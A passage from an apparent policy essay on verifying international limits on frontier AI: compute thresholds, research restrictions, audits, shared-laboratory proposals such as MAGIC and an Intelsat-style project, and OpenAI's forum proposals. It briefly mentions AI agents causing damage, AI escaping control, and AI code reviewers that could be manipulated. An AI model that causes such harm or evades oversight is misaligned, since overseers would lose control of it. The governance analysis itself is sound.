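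But many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones. Few people have the skills for this research, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also expects most of them to obey a law with serious penalties. He informally guesses that the remaining research effort would be 1–10% of its previous level.

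He lists 28 measures that might help with the rest:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations and researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring of work computers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, checking what running models are asked to do |
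| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping research-capable AI and advanced algorithms from spreading |

Some methods of verifying a limit on AI development have good precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Scher suggests authorizing searches with warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has approved. Governments could begin using these methods fairly soon, because the methods depend more on trained people and new laws than on new technology.

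Automated code review is less ready. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations, without showing human inspectors the company's other secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system had received all the relevant code, was competent and could not be manipulated. Relying on an AI system to enforce a ban on more capable AI also assumes that people can already trust one with an important job, which is part of what the ban's supporters doubt.

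Using lie detectors to screen large numbers of people would also produce many false positives. Suppose 30 of 30,000 relevant researchers are breaking the rules, and a lie detector catches 80% of the guilty but wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 24 offenders and about 3,000 innocent people. Scher accepts that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, and he would use weak signals only to prompt further investigation, but in this example more than 99% of those investigations would be of innocent people.

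Checks like these intrude on people as well as buildings. Inspectors could see researchers' messages, question them about their work and search their homes. Governments have found it hard to agree on much smaller demands. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

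As AI systems take over more of the research, monitoring it may raise fewer legal and moral objections, because inspectors would be watching software instead of people. But software is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. If a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer could do useful research, inspectors would have very little to look for.

### What better algorithms do to a threshold

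Research matters so much to verification because better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, the chips needed to repeat today's 10²⁶ result in 90 days fall quickly:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
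|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ would stop catching this result almost immediately, and even one of 10²⁴ would miss it after just over two and a half years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch many more sites and account for a larger share of the work at each.

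The figures in the last rows are probably exaggerated. Scher notes that some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a sixfold gain at the frontier may not mean a sixfold gain on 25 chips. But AI systems that do more of the research could speed up efficiency gains.

Restrictions on research could slow this decline considerably. Suppose that progress is proportional to research effort. At 10% of the effort, algorithms would improve by a factor of 6⁰·¹, or about 1.2, each year. The hundredfold fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would then take about 26 years, long enough for the decades of safety research that MIRI wants. The assumption is crude, because the people who carried on might be unusually able or have AI systems to help them. But it shows how much a durable compute limit depends on research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the agreement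 to verify.

### What a threshold still catches

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 show that this problem already exists. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and called the disclosure "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute.

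A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models this year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that relying on that number alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. A 90-day training run at 10²⁵ needs about 3,200 chips, which inspectors might still be able to find.

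Outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so an inspectorate that relied on public estimates could easily misjudge which models exceeded a compute limit. It would need the companies' own records and a way to check them.

The threshold still has some use. A reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms also help developers with the most chips, so one that combines the newest methods with a very large training run can still build a more capable model than one that has only the methods. A compute limit can restrict that combination, and it applies before the model exists to be tested. It is much worse at permanently preventing anyone from building a particular ability, because someone who needs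 32,000 chips to build a dangerous system this year may need only a few hundred later.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however few operations the developer used, so this limit would not become outdated as training becomes more efficient. But it covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns through practice to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

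A limit on pre-training loss could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such a limit worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could adapt their models to the measure. They would use it alongside other limits.

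### Auditing the whole developer

Another approach is to look at a company's total computing rather than at single training runs, because a model's training may look small on paper even when its developer is one of the largest users of compute in the world. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ run in the example would cost about $140 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion, enough to pay for about 70 such runs.

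*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A regulator could then oversee everything such a company did, including its work on models that fell below a threshold. This approach would work well for the few companies that now lead the field, but it would miss a small group that needed only a few hundred chips.

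Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring how a company divides its compute. The company would log every piece of work with the chip-hours used, the kind of work, the user and the model. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the share of compute that went to each kind of work. In one of their examples, work on making AI more capable takes 66% of the compute when development runs at normal speed. When development is deliberately slowed, that work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. A government could cap the share used to make AI more capable without having to decide which individual models were too powerful.

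Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not strong enough against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for slowing a company down, but not for a strict ban. If the error is a share of total compute, 6% of the capacity of 100,000 chips over 90 days is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 19 times MIRI's upper limit.

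Companies might also relabel capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which keeps the audit manageable. But Scher's evidence that many valuable innovations began with only a few chips suggests that these activities may not be negligible. The rule makes more sense for slowing the testing of ideas at scale than for stopping people from having them.

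An auditor could examine more than compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Both relate more directly to the danger of recursive self-improvement than the amount of compute does. So far Anthropic is measuring itself, but it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check the measurements, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

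In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) propose governing frontier AI through audits. They argue that its development and deployment can be limited in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Limits on deployment would cover some of what a training threshold misses, because a finished model can still do damage, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Auditors could check both what a company is building and how it uses the result internally.

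*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A government that accepts this still needs timely evidence that the other is holding back. An auditor who visits once a year might learn of a 90-day training run nine months after it ended. Audits also cover only the developers that a government discloses, so they would have to be combined with chip tracking.

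Finding enough auditors could be difficult. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would need people with much the same skills as these engineers and could easily lose them to the companies they inspect.

The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda wants technical work on verification to start even if an agreement seems unlikely. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and warns against planning only for the worst case. An inspection system that makes cheating slow, expensive and likely to leak can be worth having even if a perfect one is impossible. The American think tank IFP has urged the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.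 The secure processors and trusted data centres needed for verification would take years to build. If a crisis produced a treaty before they were ready, governments would have to rely on inspectors inside each other's data centres, the kind of access they are least willing to give.

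## Proposals for a single shared laboratory

States that built advanced AI together would have less need to send inspectors into each other's laboratories, because they would all have people in the same one. Several proposals since 2023 follow this reasoning. In the strictest, one international laboratory would develop AGI and no one else would be allowed to. This arrangement is closer to Baruch's plan for international ownership of nuclear plants than to the IAEA.

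### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the fullest early proposal for a single shared laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They think that checks on finished models come too late, because a model's abilities can grow quickly during training. In their view, someone has to watch every advanced training run from the start and be able to abort it, which requires a single facility with a monopoly on such runs.

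Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, which MIRI later chose as its upper limit. Cloud-computing companies would refuse larger jobs, members would check one another's enforcement, and export controls would keep AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that no country would need new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That is less convincing for a developer such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would be policing itself.

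The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and look for designs whose behaviour people could understand and limit. They would build something more capable only after proving the previous system safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow, such as a cure for a disease, and all members would receive them, since sharing a discovery costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems able to do much of the economy's work would come later, and members would share the profits.

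For security, the building would have no internet connection, and staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. As evidence that a large project can keep secrets, they cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos got the information they wanted. Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up together, is an even less encouraging precedent. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch contractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

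Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. A single laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to guard. A method that got the same ability from a smaller model might make the laboratory's own systems safer, but if it leaked, outsiders could use it to build much stronger systems. Wide membership also conflicts with secrecy, so they propose that every member join the ban and share the benefits, but that only a vetted few see the research.

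The paper deliberately leaves aside how to persuade governments to join. It also contains no voting rule, so a country would give up its own frontier AI without knowing how much say it would have over the project that replaced it. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the plan, promises "democratic oversight" of the laboratory, but that oversight would depend on the missing voting rule.

### Hogarth's island

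Six months earlier, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth had described a similar arrangement in the *Financial Times* article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). In his thought experiment, experts trying to build superintelligence would work on "The Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell a system elsewhere only once it was provably safe.

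Hogarth, who owned a small stake in Anthropic, also wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Neither he nor Hausenloy and colleagues explained what would happen to the investors' money. That problem is now much bigger. In 2023, Hogarth was alarmed that at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion between them. Anthropic alone now spends about half that amount in three months on computing and infrastructure.

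### What CERN can and cannot teach

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly because none of them alone could match American physics. It now has 25 members, which pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget, but every member has one vote on the Council that governs the laboratory. The Council decides most questions by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget.

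An AI laboratory could copy CERN's system of contributions fairly easily. Equal votes would be harder to copy, since the United States would have no more say than Slovenia over a technology in which it leads the world. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. MAGIC would have to keep its most important results secret, because a published method for building AGI would allow others to break the ban.

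Hogarth presents CERN as proof that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. But companies were never competing to sell particle collisions. States joined CERN to get something they could not afford alone, whereas Anthropic alone spends several times CERN's annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs on computing each quarter. CERN also never needed to stop a rival. The Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, competed with it until 2011, and physics probably benefited. Even though particle physics has so little military value, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

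### "CERN for AI" in practice

The phrase has become popular partly because it is vague. Brundage slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but acknowledges that it could mean various things.

The best-known supporter of a single shared laboratory is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one, he said he thought he would. He said he had long dreamed of an "international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards. He had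 told Axios (2025) much the same a year earlier at the Paris AI summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

Hassabis has never specified who would own such a laboratory or vote in it. The detailed plan he published in July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, did not include one. He proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that regulates US stockbrokers. Companies would submit models to it for testing up to 30 days before release. The body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, but the companies would remain competitors.

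European plans under the same name have a different purpose. The think tank CFG, the International Center for Future Generations, wants the European Union to build trustworthy general-purpose AI and strengthen its own economy. The laboratory would have one site for its researchers and up to five for its computers, accept money from companies it has screened, and admit like-minded non-EU countries. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes permanent research teams alongside programme directors who can fund outsiders. The plan would not stop anyone else's work, so it would add a competitor to the AI race.

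The European Commission has applied the "CERN for AI" label to smaller projects. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a €20 billion scheme for large AI computing centres to a CERN for AI, and that November the Commission began a pilot programme for AI in science with just over €100 million. Italian advocates were still calling for a full-scale one in the summer of 2026. Kettmaier argued in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (2026) that it would amount to a new European constitution, because it would settle who owns and governs the infrastructure. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) reported a Nobel laureate's call for a European version in August.

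CERN itself is planning something much more modest. In October 2026, it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model for physicists, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). The partners did not disclose a budget.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer model for an AI project than CERN, because satellites, like AI, were commercially valuable and strategically important. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built the network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would serve only rich countries. It signed interim agreements with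 a small group of allies in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

Members put in capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. Votes depended on usage. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, 8.5% was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the United States could then go ahead without Europe. In return for these terms, it promised to renegotiate, and its vote was capped at 40% from 1973.

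Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Companies could buy non-voting shares, which deals with the investors better than MAGIC does.

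The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 1% of all shares this way. The remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

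The second of those conditions is missing from the draft treaty in the appendix. Without it, the United States could make every major decision by itself if companies bought all the shares for sale and those shares did not count in votes. It would then hold 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%.

No government has adopted any of these proposals, and most of them leave open the questions a government would probably ask first.

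| Proposal | Owner | Votes | Who gets the models | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | No rule given | Members share the benefits, but few see the research | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations |
| Hogarth's island | An intergovernmental body | No rule given | Buyers, once a system is provably safe | Illegal |
| Hassabis's CERN for AI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Meant to benefit all humanity | No specific ban |
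| CFG's CERN for AI | A European public institution with some private funding | Details vary, with democratic oversight | Participating governments and companies share the benefits | Legal |
| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholding states and companies | By shares, with 52% for the United States | Members, and others in good standing, which can buy restricted access | Illegal above 10²⁷ operations without permission |

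### Whether one project would end the race

The main argument for a shared laboratory is that a developer without competitors has no reason to neglect safety. It could spend a year testing a system without worrying that somebody else would release one first. But this is only true if nobody outside the laboratory can catch up, so the members would still need the same chip registers and inspections as under a treaty without a laboratory.

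Working slowly also makes the ban harder to maintain. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each year of secretly building AGI first. If the laboratory needs three years, the chance that nobody beats it is 0.95³, or about 86%. If it needs ten years because its researchers insist on proof of safety, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A monopoly would simplify inspectors' work in one respect, because they would not have to decide whether a large training run was dangerous. Any unauthorised run above the limit would be illegal. But the limit has to be set at the right level. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times MAGIC's, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of Forethought's figure. Forethought would let the project change the limit as algorithms improve, and the project would have to do so immediately.

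Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but under easier conditions than a shared AGI laboratory would face. The American government controlled the rockets its allies needed. The Soviet Union had its own rockets and started a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. Even a small rival AGI project could do enormous harm if it were careless.

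Forethought leaves China, the obvious candidate for such a project, out of the founding group because it presumes Washington would refuse to include it. It also leaves out Taiwan so that China might join later. Countries that stopped their own frontier training would get shares in the project, access to its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued would lose all AI-related trade. China might reasonably think it was being asked to give up its own AI for a minority stake in an American project that was about to train much larger models. MAGIC would include China from the start, which makes it more plausible that the race would end but would make the treaty much harder to negotiate.

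### The power of a single laboratory

If only one laboratory may build AGI, whoever controls it may have no rival. Forethought considers this the main danger after the race itself, and prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American project because each member would fear being pushed aside and demand checks on the others. Under its proposal, half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to a switch to shut down the data centres. The model would be encrypted and its parts divided among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock it.

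These are sensible precautions against theft, but they are weaker against a host government that decides to take over. Computers ordinarily have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of those computers would be in the United States, where soldiers could seize the building and try to disable the switch. The founders would also be checking only each other, so people in countries with 1% of the shares would depend on the goodwill of governments they did not elect.

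Forethought worries that bureaucracy in a single laboratory might lead to incompetence and even to AI escaping control, and that centralisation might slow innovation compared with well-regulated private companies. It is uncertain how much power the laboratory would have. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) acknowledge in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that competitors might soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, and that governments might adapt to the change without much difficulty. In that case the monopoly would be less dangerous, but there would also be less reason to create it.

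### Building it together or not at all

A shared laboratory makes sense only if somebody should build AGI. Putting several governments in charge of superintelligence doesn't help people who object to superintelligence itself, and Forethought's version of the laboratory might bring it sooner. The proposal acknowledges this, but treats earlier AGI as a drawback worth accepting if the developers can stop and start as they choose.

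Defenders reply that AGI is coming anyway and that the realistic alternatives are worse. Forethought compares its proposed project with a US government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project, and tentatively prefers its own. The comparison leaves out a ban. This is a serious gap, because the plan already requires governments to stop every unauthorised frontier project in the world, and governments that could do that could probably stop their own project too.

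States may be more willing to give up their own projects if they get a share in a common one. A shared laboratory would offer them cures, profits and some influence, as well as the safety a ban offers. Whether that is enough to persuade them depends on how close AGI seems. Forethought thinks allies might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States to get a place in the project, but only if they believed they would otherwise lose all power. Forethought described its draft as work in progress on a line of research it did not plan to continue, though it wanted a good version ready in case political opinion changed suddenly.

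MAGIC comes closer to satisfying the prohibitionists because its researchers would have to stop if they could not prove their systems safe. That requirement would make it, in effect, a ban with an exemption for safety research, which answers Ball's question about how such research could continue under a prohibition. The risk is that the laboratory's scientists, and the governments that had funded it for years, would be eager to accept a doubtful proof.

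The order in which a ban and a shared laboratory are introduced may matter more than the choice between them. MIRI's researchers would halt development first and consider a single project only later. Hausenloy and colleagues also expected the ban to come first, with the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoriums that could later lead to a treaty and a laboratory. Miotti was still asking for that first step in June 2026.

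## OpenAI's proposals for an international forum led by the United States

OpenAI would lose much of its business under a global ban, but it has asked for international oversight of AI since 2023. Over time, its proposals have described standards in more detail and given the overseer less power.

### From inspectors to a coalition of democracies

In May 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. Less capable models, including open-source ones, would need no licence or audit. The founders rejected a ban on superintelligence because they thought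 it would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

Altman made similar proposals in person that spring. In May he suggested to the US Congress that a new agency license the strongest models and withdraw licences where necessary, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of a later interview. In Abu Dhabi in June, he warned of an "existential risk" and recommended a body like the IAEA, The Star reported in *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*.

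Altman's aim had changed a year later, when he wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that dictatorships use to consolidate power. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* summarises the article. Fortune (2024) listed the four steps he wanted an American-led coalition to take: protect its lead with better security, build many more data centres and power plants, agree on export controls and investment rules, and develop models for setting global norms. The first three steps were mainly about staying ahead, and only the last concerned governing AI.

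Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at a summit in India in February 2026, saying the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly to changing circumstances (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported a body that the United States would lead and China could join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested creating it by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the safety institutes that other governments were setting up. These institutes mostly study and test models, so a network of them would be much weaker than the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

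By the G7 summit in France in June, the proposal had become a forum for "the different democratic countries", as Lehane put it in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates financial rules among governments but cannot force them to comply.

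### Access to models as a reward

Altman published the plan in the *Financial Times* in early July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his description of a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts.

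Altman (2026) writes in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the article's Arabic translation in the newspaper *Al Bayan*, that a country would become a member by following the forum's rules. As an incentive, companies in that country would get reliable access to advanced systems by undergoing regular audits and certification.

For example, if a Polish bank wanted to use the strongest American model to find security holes in its software, Poland would have to accept the forum's rules and an auditor would have to certify the bank. The bank could lose access to the model if it failed its audit or Poland broke the rules. Altman does not specify who would conduct the audits, who would judge a country's compliance, or whether companies that only use AI would face the same checks as those that develop it.

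Governments had just seen that they could lose access to frontier models. In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company briefly withdrew both models. It restored Fable 5 around the time Altman's article appeared. At the G7, Lehane said he hoped common standards would help ensure continued access to such models. But Altman's plan would not prevent the US government from cutting off a member that had followed every rule, so members would have to rely on the government's promise of access.

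The incentive also does not apply to the companies that most need oversight. Altman wants the forum to govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race, yet OpenAI does not need anyone's permission to use its own models. Members would have to threaten OpenAI with some other penalty, such as refusing to buy from a developer that failed an audit, but the article does not include one.

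### Why a country with weak AI companies might join

Most countries would give up little by accepting limits on frontier development, because they do hardly any. According to a UN scientific panel's report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Governments in this last group might gladly accept limits in exchange for models that their hospitals and companies can use. The IAEA's help with civilian nuclear power rests on a similar bargain.

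The value of joining the forum depends on what a country could get without joining. Suppose the strongest American models would add $10 billion a year to its economy, while models that anyone can download would add $8 billion. Membership would then be worth $2 billion a year, minus the cost of the audits and rules. It would be worth less if downloadable models quickly caught up with each new generation. A wider gap would make membership more attractive, but would also make it harder to leave.

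A government may worry more about depending on American models than about the cost of audits. A ministry that ran its tax system on one would have reason to accept the forum's next rule even if it thought the rule was bad. The UN panel traced the divide between countries partly to their unequal influence over how AI develops, and access alone does not change that. Smaller countries would therefore need votes in the forum as well as access, and Altman has not proposed a voting system.

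### Why China might stay out

China has its own AI developers, so the reward is worth less to it. In the October interview that Huxiu summarised, Altman said OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. Chinese leaders might want that model, but probably not enough to let a forum led by their main rival audit their companies. The audits could expose commercial and military secrets, and China could lose its access in the next trade dispute.

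OpenAI's language has made the invitation less convincing. In May, Lehane spoke of including China, but in June he spoke of democratic countries. In July, Altman again described the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). A government described as the opponent is unlikely to trust the forum's analysis to be impartial.

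China's alternative to an American-led forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July. If that organisation provides useful AI without American audits, countries can bargain with both bodies for better terms, and both may have to relax their conditions to attract members.

China belongs to the IAEA, and Altman points out that governments created that agency early in the Cold War. Beijing might join an AI forum to influence its rules, especially if it could help write them from the beginning. Starting with the G7, as Altman suggests, would make this harder, because other countries would settle the terms before China joined. If China stayed out, the forum could still make American models safer to use abroad, but it would do little to reassure the United States or China that the other was not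 racing.

### Shared standards instead of licences

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September 2026. Under its proposal, the United States would lead the work through CAISI and national industry bodies, building on safety institutes in ten other countries, not including China. Two days after publication, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

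Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, says the standards would cover three subjects. Developers would measure their progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does by itself. They would agree on which automated research requires immediate human review. They would also classify and report incidents on a common severity scale, so that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would receive the same rating in Tokyo as in Washington.

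Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI compares this to aviation and finance, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. The standards would not be licences or require approval before a model's release.

| Proposal | What the international body would do | Intended members | What members would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Inspect, audit and test the most advanced projects, and restrict their models | Not specified | The authority's decisions on projects above a threshold |
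| May 2026 | Set safety standards, perhaps through linked national institutes | The United States as leader, with China able to join | Not specified |
| July 2026 | Set standards, analyse risks and make access depend on compliance | The United States as leader, perhaps starting with the G7 | Common rules and audits of their companies |
| September 2026 | Develop shared measurements, rules for human oversight and incident reports | The United States as leader, with other countries | Only the standards they choose to adopt |

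The proposed body lost most of its power while OpenAI's own warnings grew more urgent. US policy may partly explain this change. Tanner and colleagues note that a US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI's September proposal stays within that limit, so it seems designed to be acceptable to the administration.

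There is also a practical case for beginning with measurement. Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on automated research until people agree on how to measure it, and an incident report needs little of the technology that verifying a training limit would require. OpenAI took a stronger position at home. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and wanted compatible international standards to cover when development should slow or stop. National laws could then supply the legal force that the international standards lacked, but a country that wanted to attract developers could decline to pass them.

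On 30 November, Altman and Brockman moved back towards restrictions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at successive thresholds, but the first threshold and the test for passing it remain undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

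### Chesterman and Hall's objection

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall answered Altman's July article within days. They accepted that his forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise alone, but found it striking that he did not mention the United Nations, which was about to hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part in the Dialogue, including those that build no AI but whose schools and labour markets it will change. Chesterman and Hall argued that companies should be heard but "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed".

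They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency instead. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and let them exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Willing states, such as Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states, could start it without waiting for the United States or China.

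Apart from helping poorer governments, the agency would do much the same work as the network OpenAI proposed in September. The proposals differ mainly on who would be in charge. Chesterman and Hall's version would have a better claim to speak for the countries that use AI, but if the two leading powers stayed out, its members would have no authority over the main frontier developers. Their best means of pressure would be to refuse together to buy models whose makers withheld test results. OpenAI's version would start with the United States, which has authority over most of those developers but has shown little interest in using it internationally.

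### Who benefits from the rules

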